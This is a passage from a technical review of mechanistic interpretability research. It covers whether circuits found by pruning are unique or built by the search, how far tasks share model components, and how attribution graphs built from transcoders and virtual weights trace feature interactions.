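1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges.
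2. Divide the range of possible sums into small cells.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and have almost the same effect. If a cell is crowded enough, it must contain two circuits with few edges in common, since only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one.
4. If the model's top answer leads by more than twice the largest change that pruning makes to any logit, pruning can't change the answer.

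A model with 40 edges has about 848 million possible circuits of 10 edges. If each edge adds between −1 and 1 to the logit difference, the sum for each circuit lies between −10 and 10. Dividing that range into intervals of width 0.01 gives 2,000 intervals, with an average of more than 420,000 circuits in each.

That count is for one prompt, but a circuit has to give the right result on every prompt. With three prompts there are 8 billion cells, more than the number of circuits. The same problem limits the proof for GPT-2 small. The proof treats the output of each head or MLP block as one removable edge, giving 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 157 prompts and two cells for each, there are 2¹⁵⁷ cells, so the counting argument no longer guarantees a match. Matches could still be common, because an edge often has similar effects on similar prompts.

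Being in the same cell shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The proof assumes that the pruned circuits stay close to the full model, which is much of what needs to be shown. It also assumes that edge effects are additive, which is doubtful when a circuit deletes 96% of the edges. The argument makes it plausible that circuits are not unique, but it doesn't establish this for real models.

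### Does the search find a circuit or build one?

Setting nearly all of a model's edges to zero puts it in a state that no text produces. The search then adjusts tens of thousands of scores until the model gives the right answers with the edges that remain. It might find a mechanism the model normally uses, or it might build a new one from the available parts (a later section describes pruning that makes a model solve a nonsense task).

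Removing circuit A gives some evidence that circuit B is not an independent mechanism in the intact model. The model without A still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and about 30,000 others, yet it chooses the right name only 46.2% of the time. Both circuits may need the 96 edges they share, in which case they are not really separate. Or the rest of the model may interfere with B, in which case B works only when nearly everything else is removed.

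The search also rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail, so the low score is partly a result of training. Deleting over a thousand edges might seriously damage the model whichever edges they are. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) controls for this by deleting the same number of edges at random and comparing the results.

Chen and colleagues say that the alternative circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", unlike backup heads, which respond to an ablation. They point out that each circuit works alone and that the model fails without it. They also note that circuits vary when deleted edges carry corrupted activations instead of zeros. This last point is their best answer, because it shows that zeros aren't the only source of the variety. But Edge Pruning also optimises its choice of edges, so its circuits could be built too. Showing that a circuit is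 active in normal operation would require tests on the intact model:

- Run the model on two prompts with different answers, then copy only the signals on B's edges from one run into the other. If the model uses B, its answer should tend to follow the copied signals, and much more often than with an equal number of random edges.
- Compare what each component does in the pruned and intact models. If head 10.7 attends equally to all tokens in one and mainly to a name in the other, the circuit hasn't preserved the head's role.
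- Delete the first circuit from the model and search the remaining edges for another.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the last of these tests to circuits that process whether something is alive. After deleting the first circuit from each of four models, the researchers ran EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages gradients, on the remaining edges. The best new circuits had a faithfulness close to zero. This is evidence against fully independent alternatives, at least on that task, but it doesn't rule out alternatives that share a few essential edges with the first circuit, since deleting that circuit would disable them too.

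Circuits can also look different because a search selects arbitrarily among edges that do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. Some prompts contained only rare words and others only common ones. Circuits from different frequency groups overlapped by 37% to 76%, depending on the model, which was only slightly less than the overlap between circuits from repeated searches within one group.

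Their further tests suggest that the circuits perform the same computation. Edges that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

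The same study shows how a lenient test can hide differences between circuits. If researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, they restore many edges the search had deleted. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much less agreement between circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit, such as the ablation method and the output measure, and obtained 7,561 usable results. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%. Agreement on which prompts the circuits got right was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the circuits are hardly interchangeable.

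Many of these circuits barely do the task, though. About a third have only 10 edges, and the smallest do little better than guessing. But agreement was also close to chance among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, so comparing circuits prompt by prompt can reveal differences that average accuracy doesn't show. One would have to use harder prompts or compare the sizes of the logit differences to distinguish two circuits that both score 100%, like A and B.

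### One circuit can hide several mechanisms

All these comparisons assume that the model does a task in only one way. Discovery methods such as EAP make the same assumption when they score every edge on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the highest averages. If half the examples depend on one edge and half on another, both edges can end up in the circuit, although no single example uses both. An edge that matters for only a few examples may drop out.

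Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing tasks. One was adding numbers. Another was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
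|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit does badly on the other task's examples, but the mixed circuit does well on both because it is mostly a combination of the two. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. You can't tell from the mixed circuit's high faithfulness that it combines the other two.

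The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another, and counted a failure when it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In sequence completion, the model continues a pattern from the prompt.

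| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of different mechanisms. When one variant's circuit works on the other variant but not the reverse, the first variant may need everything the second needs and a bit more. Some of these differences are large, however. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

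Rai and colleagues' solution, called data-driven circuit discovery, is to group the examples before looking for circuits. The version they tested has five steps:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each example's pattern of marked edges into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the main ways in which the patterns differ.
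4. Group examples with similar numbers, using a standard clustering method.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

The method separated different tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion into seven groups, each containing examples from only one task. The circuits from these groups worked on their own task but had near-zero faithfulness on almost all examples of the other. Random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

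Within a task, the results were more modest. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, the method mostly put the variants into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this. Random grouping produced such a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups in these tests, because the method's automatic choice produced too many.

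Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. The method relies on imprecise gradient estimates, and different edge patterns do not always mean different computations, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the copying task. Swapping activations between two groups would test more directly whether the model solves both in the same way. If it does, activations that represent the same intermediate step should be interchangeable even when the two circuits share few edges.

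## Do different tasks use different components?

To edit or disable one behaviour without harming others, a researcher has to find parts of the model that mainly serve that behaviour. Some editing methods change a stored fact by rewriting the weights of particular MLP blocks. If those blocks also help with arithmetic or grammar, the edit may damage those abilities too. Finding a small circuit for each task doesn't rule out this overlap, since every circuit could include the same few parts.

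Shared components are more helpful to someone who only wants to understand the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model used separate components for every task, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

### Two tasks that use mostly the same heads

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. The prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They used path patching and found 32 important heads, of which 25 (78%) were in the circuits for both tasks. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

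The two circuits also work similarly. Both detect a repeated word and use it to steer the heads that copy the answer. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the copying away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads pass on which object the question is about, while the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and don't help.

GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and a negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Part of this gain is expected, because the negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. The experiment shows that these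 heads can work together on a new task, but it doesn't show that they normally do, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

Other early studies also compared related tasks. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) compared the circuits that continue sequences of numerals, number words and months, and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared ten operations on strings of symbols. Both found shared components. But a component that two tasks share may be one that every task needs, in which case sharing it is weak evidence that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Finding out whether a component is that general requires comparing unrelated tasks.

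### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made that comparison with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a school science test called ARC. They used five models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

They scored every unit on 1,000 examples of each task, using EAP-IG and RelP, the two gradient-based methods described earlier. In one version the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and in the other they were single MLP neurons. The top 10% of units formed the circuit for that example. The task circuit then consisted of all units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They measured three things:

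- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. High reuse means the circuit is consistent from one example to the next.
- Necessity compares ablating the task circuit with ablating a random set of other units, matched for size and type. It is the difference in the remaining accuracy, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If the intact model scores 90%, the random ablation leaves 60% and the circuit ablation leaves 15%, necessity is (60 − 15)/90 = 0.5.
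- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
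| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but hardly specific: ablating another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as ablating its own. Circuits of neurons are specific, but they are not consistent. These results come from zero ablation. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

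The contrast is partly due to how much of the model is removed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and in Gemma 2 2B it contains 24 of 26. A model without these blocks is unlikely to manage any task, which limits how large the gap can be. Too few blocks are also left to form a properly matched random control. Removing a neuron circuit takes out far less, about 1% of the MLP neurons on average in Gemma 2 2B. When Li and Subramani enlarged the example circuits from 10% to 30% of all neurons, the EAP-IG gap for neurons shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

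A further experiment suggests that dose isn't the whole explanation. For each pair of tasks, the researchers split the components into those shared by both circuits and those found in only one, then ablated each set separately. They used only components that appeared in every example's circuit, which made the sets smaller. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. But for the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least about as much as their own.

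### What are the shared components?

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Head 4.10 gives about three quarters of its attention to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern known as an attention sink. Head 15.18 attends mainly to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens that matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and focuses on the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. None of the three heads seems tied to a single task.

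The MLP blocks are harder to interpret. One possible reason they appear in every circuit is that they do general work that all tasks depend on, such as turning tokens into a form that later layers can use. Training results from another model, OLMo-2-1B, fit this idea. With a stricter threshold of 95% of examples, reuse was highest (44% to 67%) in the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model was still close to chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks. It declined after that. Components that recur across examples of a task the model can't yet do are unlikely to be a mechanism for that task.

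Superposition could also explain why the tasks' blocks overlap, since separate computations may use different neurons or directions inside the same block. In support of this, no two tasks' neuron circuits overlapped by more than 0.19, apart from the two halves of ARC, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

The scoring may also favour MLP blocks because of their size. A block in Llama-3.2-3B gets one score for the combined effect of 8,192 neurons, while the attention in the same layer is divided among 24 heads. Blocks could therefore rank near the top on any task, even if each task used different neurons within them. They make up only 4% of the model's components but about half of its addition circuit. But removing the components two tasks shared did more damage than removing those exclusive to one task, on every task except addition, so the blocks' importance isn't merely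 an effect of the scoring.

All three explanations could be true at once, and the neuron results for Gemma 2 2B suggest a mixture. Ablating the addition task's neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. Ablating another task's neuron circuit still removed, on average, 26% to 31% of the model's accuracy on addition, ARC and the colour questions. Neurons separate the tasks much better than blocks do, but not completely.

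### Low reuse may not mean a different mechanism

Even when reuse is only 4%, a small set of neurons can recur across examples and account for much of the model's performance while most of each example's circuit changes. Each example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons, many of which probably matter very little. For the hard half of ARC, only 173 neurons appear in at least half of the example circuits. Ablating them removed more than half of the model's accuracy, about as much as if it had started guessing among four answers. This fits the finding of Arora and colleagues that about 200 neurons can account for most of what MLP blocks contribute to subject-verb agreement.

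Reuse can also be low because the units represent the content of a prompt. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each example separately made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. The second ablation removes far more features, so the comparison isn't even. But it's plausible, as Li and Subramani suggest, that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples. A feature for "Mary" can't recur in prompts about other people, even if the model follows the same steps every time.

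Dictionary features didn't otherwise resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and they were about as specific as the neurons. Their main advantage was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features per task instead of 2,242 neurons. The evidence is preliminary and comes from a single model. In one layer, the autoencoder also failed to reconstruct 53% of the variation in the model's activations, and the experiment left this unreconstructed part in place when it ablated features.

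### Edges make tasks look more separate

Two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits made of edges, the connections between components, for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the tasks concerned grammar and word meaning, and half concerned things like facts, reasoning and tracking objects. The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11. Pairs of grammar and word-meaning tasks overlapped only slightly more, at 0.15, so there was no sign of a single language circuit.

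However, when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, it did better if both tasks were from the same group. A few important shared edges could produce this result even when the overall overlap is low.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a similar division with more closely controlled tasks. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled the circuit for the same calculation written in words, but not the circuit for spelling the expression out. The circuits therefore depended on the task as well as the input. The researchers also asked the model which term to calculate first in "6 + 2 * 5" and which word heads the smallest phrase in "many students study". Both questions are about structure, but neither circuit worked for the other question.

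Circuit size affected some of these results. When circuits were fixed at 2.5% of edges, the spelling-out circuit in Llama-3.1-8B could also do some arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit included edges that spelling out, the easier task, didn't need. In Qwen3-8B, using the smallest circuit that was faithful enough made the division between arithmetic and language clearer.

This doesn't show that one could remove arithmetic without harming language, because circuits that fail on each other's tasks can still share parts. Suppose task A needs parts x and a, and task B needs parts x and b. Neither task's circuit can do the other task, because each lacks a part the other task needs. But removing A's circuit from the model also removes x, so B fails too. Safe editing depends on whether B can work without A's circuit, and running A's circuit on B only tests whether that circuit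 is sufficient for B.

The edge experiments also preserve much of the model's general processing, because edges outside the circuit carry values from a similar prompt. If an MLP block computes the same thing for both prompts, its contribution stays almost the same. Zero and mean ablation disrupt that contribution. The edge studies can therefore find separate circuits for two tasks even if the model would fail at both tasks without the same blocks.

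### The scoring method can matter more than the task

In the experiments on heads and blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' scores were weakly correlated (0.36), and EAP-IG circuits included more components from early layers.

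Circuit size alone accounts for some of the 0.56 overlap. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, an overlap of at least 0.77, even if the blocks are picked at random. High overlap in these models is therefore not evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

Changing the settings of one method can have a similar effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), EAP-IG produced a Greater-Than circuit that overlapped by only 0.086 with the study's reference circuit after changes to how it combined scores across examples and which replacement values it used. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG circuits also shift when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. It proposes CEAP, a method whose circuits were at least as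 stable and about as faithful.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable. When Rai and colleagues compared variants of the same task, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's examples and 0.54 for pairs where both did. The overlap between two tasks means little unless we know how much overlap varies between repeated searches on one task with the same method and settings.

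### Which units should a researcher choose?

The right units depend on the researcher's goal. Attention heads can be good units for explaining how a model builds an answer from general operations. In the Colored Objects experiment, researchers used their knowledge of one circuit to predict how the same heads would behave on another task, which a list of task-specific neurons might not have allowed. They did not search for important MLP blocks, however, so the 78% overlap covers only attention heads.

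Whole MLP blocks are a poor choice for disabling a single behaviour. A few hundred neurons that recur across examples look more promising, provided that ablating them affects the task. On IOI, ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged, which is unsurprising because the task depends heavily on attention heads. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in activation space, since these leave the rest of a component's output unchanged.

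Whatever units they choose, researchers who plan an edit should report the damage to every other task separately. The specificity gap averages over five other circuits, so it can be large even if one of them does as much harm as the task's own circuit. This is a particular risk when tasks are related. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, three of the six tasks are multiple-choice tests, and a neuron that helps the model choose an answer's letter could matter for all three.

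## Are the connections between dictionary features sparse?

The connections between dictionary features look fairly sparse on a single prompt, largely because only a tiny share of the features is active. They look much denser across all prompts. The most careful measurement so far comes from a one-layer model, where tens of millions of connections remain even after researchers discard those with almost no effect.

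### The effect of one feature on another

Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block activates another feature after the block. If both features come from sparse autoencoders, this result holds only for the prompt tested, because the effect passes through thousands of neurons and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the input.

A transcoder avoids this problem because it replaces the block with features that each have two fixed vectors. The dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream determines how active the feature is, and the feature then adds its decoder vector to the stream in proportion. Dunefsky shows that an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one at the same token is

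effect = earlier feature's activation × (its decoder vector · later feature's encoder vector)

Only the earlier feature's activation depends on the prompt. If its decoder vector is (1, 2) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 1), their dot product is 2.5 on every prompt, so an activation of 0.4 adds 1.0 to the later feature's input. Similarly, multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embeddings of all tokens shows which tokens activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were mostly endings of Polish surnames, such as "kowski".

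An effect between two token positions also passes through an attention head, so it depends on how much the head attends from one position to the other.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and all later ones, so one feature can represent a computation that many layers repeat. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged.

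Shorter paths are easier to follow, but some of the simplicity may come from the tool. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version can't show. If the original model works that way, merging the features hides an interaction.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. When this transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks, the model's top prediction matched the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

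### Building and pruning an attribution graph

Because the replacement is so imperfect, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt before they draw a graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and layer normalisation divisors.
2. They run the transcoder on the recorded activations to see which features are active.
3. At every layer and token position, they add an error node, which contains whatever part of the MLP output the features failed to reconstruct.
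4. They hold the attention patterns, divisors and error nodes fixed.
5. They draw edges from every active feature, token embedding and error node to the later active features and the likely output tokens. An edge's strength is the source's activation times its weight on the target, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Each feature's input, before the activation threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges.

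Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. Incoming edges of +3, −2 and +1 thus become shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If A is the matrix of all the shares, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of any length, is

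B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The published diagrams are much simpler than the full graphs. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The diagram shows three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. To make the diagram, the researchers grouped similar features by hand and left out parts of the graph they considered uninteresting. The small number of boxes is therefore weak evidence that the computation has few parts.

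### How can the fixed parts hide an interaction?

The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they treat attention patterns as fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. An induction head attends to it because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word.

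An attention weight and the value it multiplies interact like an AND, as described earlier. When the weight is fixed, an attribution graph shows an edge from the component that supplies the value but none from the component that sets the weight. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so the graph would miss most of what they do.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. If about a hundred features are active at each position, a single head has about 10,000 terms for each pair of positions. Including these interactions makes the graph much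 less sparse, unless only a few of the terms matter.

Fixing the normalisation divisor has a similar effect. In the earlier four-number example, a graph with the divisor fixed at 5 shows part A contributing 0.2 and part B contributing nothing, even though A would contribute 1 without B.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the dictionary lacks a feature that combines two others, the result of that combination appears in the graph without a cause. On one prompt, a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

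In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) had earlier built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, but removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. An error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity, so counting it as one node makes a circuit look smaller than it is.

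The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them, although their suppression helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A researcher who doesn't already suspect such a mechanism would have tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

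Experiments on the original model partly support the graphs. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But the researchers held attention patterns fixed in their experiments too, so these tests couldn't reveal interactions through attention. They note that the direct effects are almost guaranteed to match, so the indirect effects are the more meaningful test. When they perturbed the original and corrected models in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

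### How much do the graphs explain?

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- Replacement is the share of influence that can be traced all the way from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node.

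Replacement is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node received 90% of its input from non-error nodes, a five-step path would score 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The table shows the published scores, including those of *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. The figures from Ameisen and colleagues are for a single prompt that they chose as an illustration.

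| Source | Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Per-layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Cross-layer, best version | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The rows from different sources aren't directly comparable because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ. Still, in the most recent results, almost 40% of the influence can't be traced back to the input, and the advantage of cross-layer transcoders is much smaller than in the 2025 example.

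Pruning lowers the scores further, since removed nodes count as errors. On another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Neither score, in any version, counts the interactions hidden by fixed attention or normalisation, so a graph could score a perfect 1 on both without showing why the model attended to "Sally".

It is also uncertain how much the features add to what neurons already show. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features, including features in attribution graphs, are imperfect copies of single neurons. Suitably processed neuron activations were about as specific in meaning as transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they used a simpler processing method, setting all activations below a threshold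 to zero. The newer result fits Arora and colleagues' finding that small sets of neurons can form faithful circuits.

### One prompt or all prompts?

A feature may have few incoming edges in the graph for one prompt even if its connections are completely dense, because the graph includes only active features, and few are active at once. Suppose a feature is connected to each of 10 million earlier features, and 88 of those are active at a given token. The graph will show at most 88 connections from that token, and different ones on the next prompt.

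The active features also vary between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Combining graphs from many prompts therefore adds new nodes as well as new edges.

To describe the connections for all prompts at once, one can use virtual weights, which are the fixed factor in Dunefsky's formula. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from feature s to feature t is

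V = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder vector)

Because of superposition, almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful to the model. Weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights. If two features are never active together, the weight between them never appears in an attribution graph.

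Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features in the 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. Some of these connections may matter on rarer text, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

One way to discount unused connections is expected residual attribution (ERA). It multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens where the target is active too:

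ERA = V × average of (source activation if the target is active, otherwise 0)

A connection with a weight of 5 gets an ERA of 0 if its two features are never active together. A connection with a weight of 0.5 gets an ERA of 0.1 if its features are active together on 10% of tokens and the source's activation is 2 on those tokens. A variant called TWERA counts tokens more heavily when the target is strongly active. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts from the top of the list.

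If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so this perfectly effective inhibitory connection appears unused under both measures. Conversely, TWERA can rank a tiny virtual weight highly just because its two features often occur together.

Global connections are easier to interpret when the domain is restricted. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition problems and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for sums ending in 5. However, addition is unusually easy to interpret because researchers can test every problem.

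### A model small enough to score its connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, which removes one source of hidden interactions. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the reconstruction error as a separate correction, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits.

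There are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 possible inputs. That gives six families of weights:

| Connection | Size | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 |
| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 |
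| Input to input, setting attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 |

There are 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original number of parameters. They are not independent, since each is a product of the model's much smaller matrices. Removing one virtual weight therefore doesn't correspond to any single change to the original parameters.

The researchers scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's output probabilities, in either direction:

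effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is taken over tokens with their output probabilities p. For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the expression becomes ½w² times the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where s is the source's activation. A large weight can have almost no effect if its target token is very unlikely whenever the source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.00001 scores 0.000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105.

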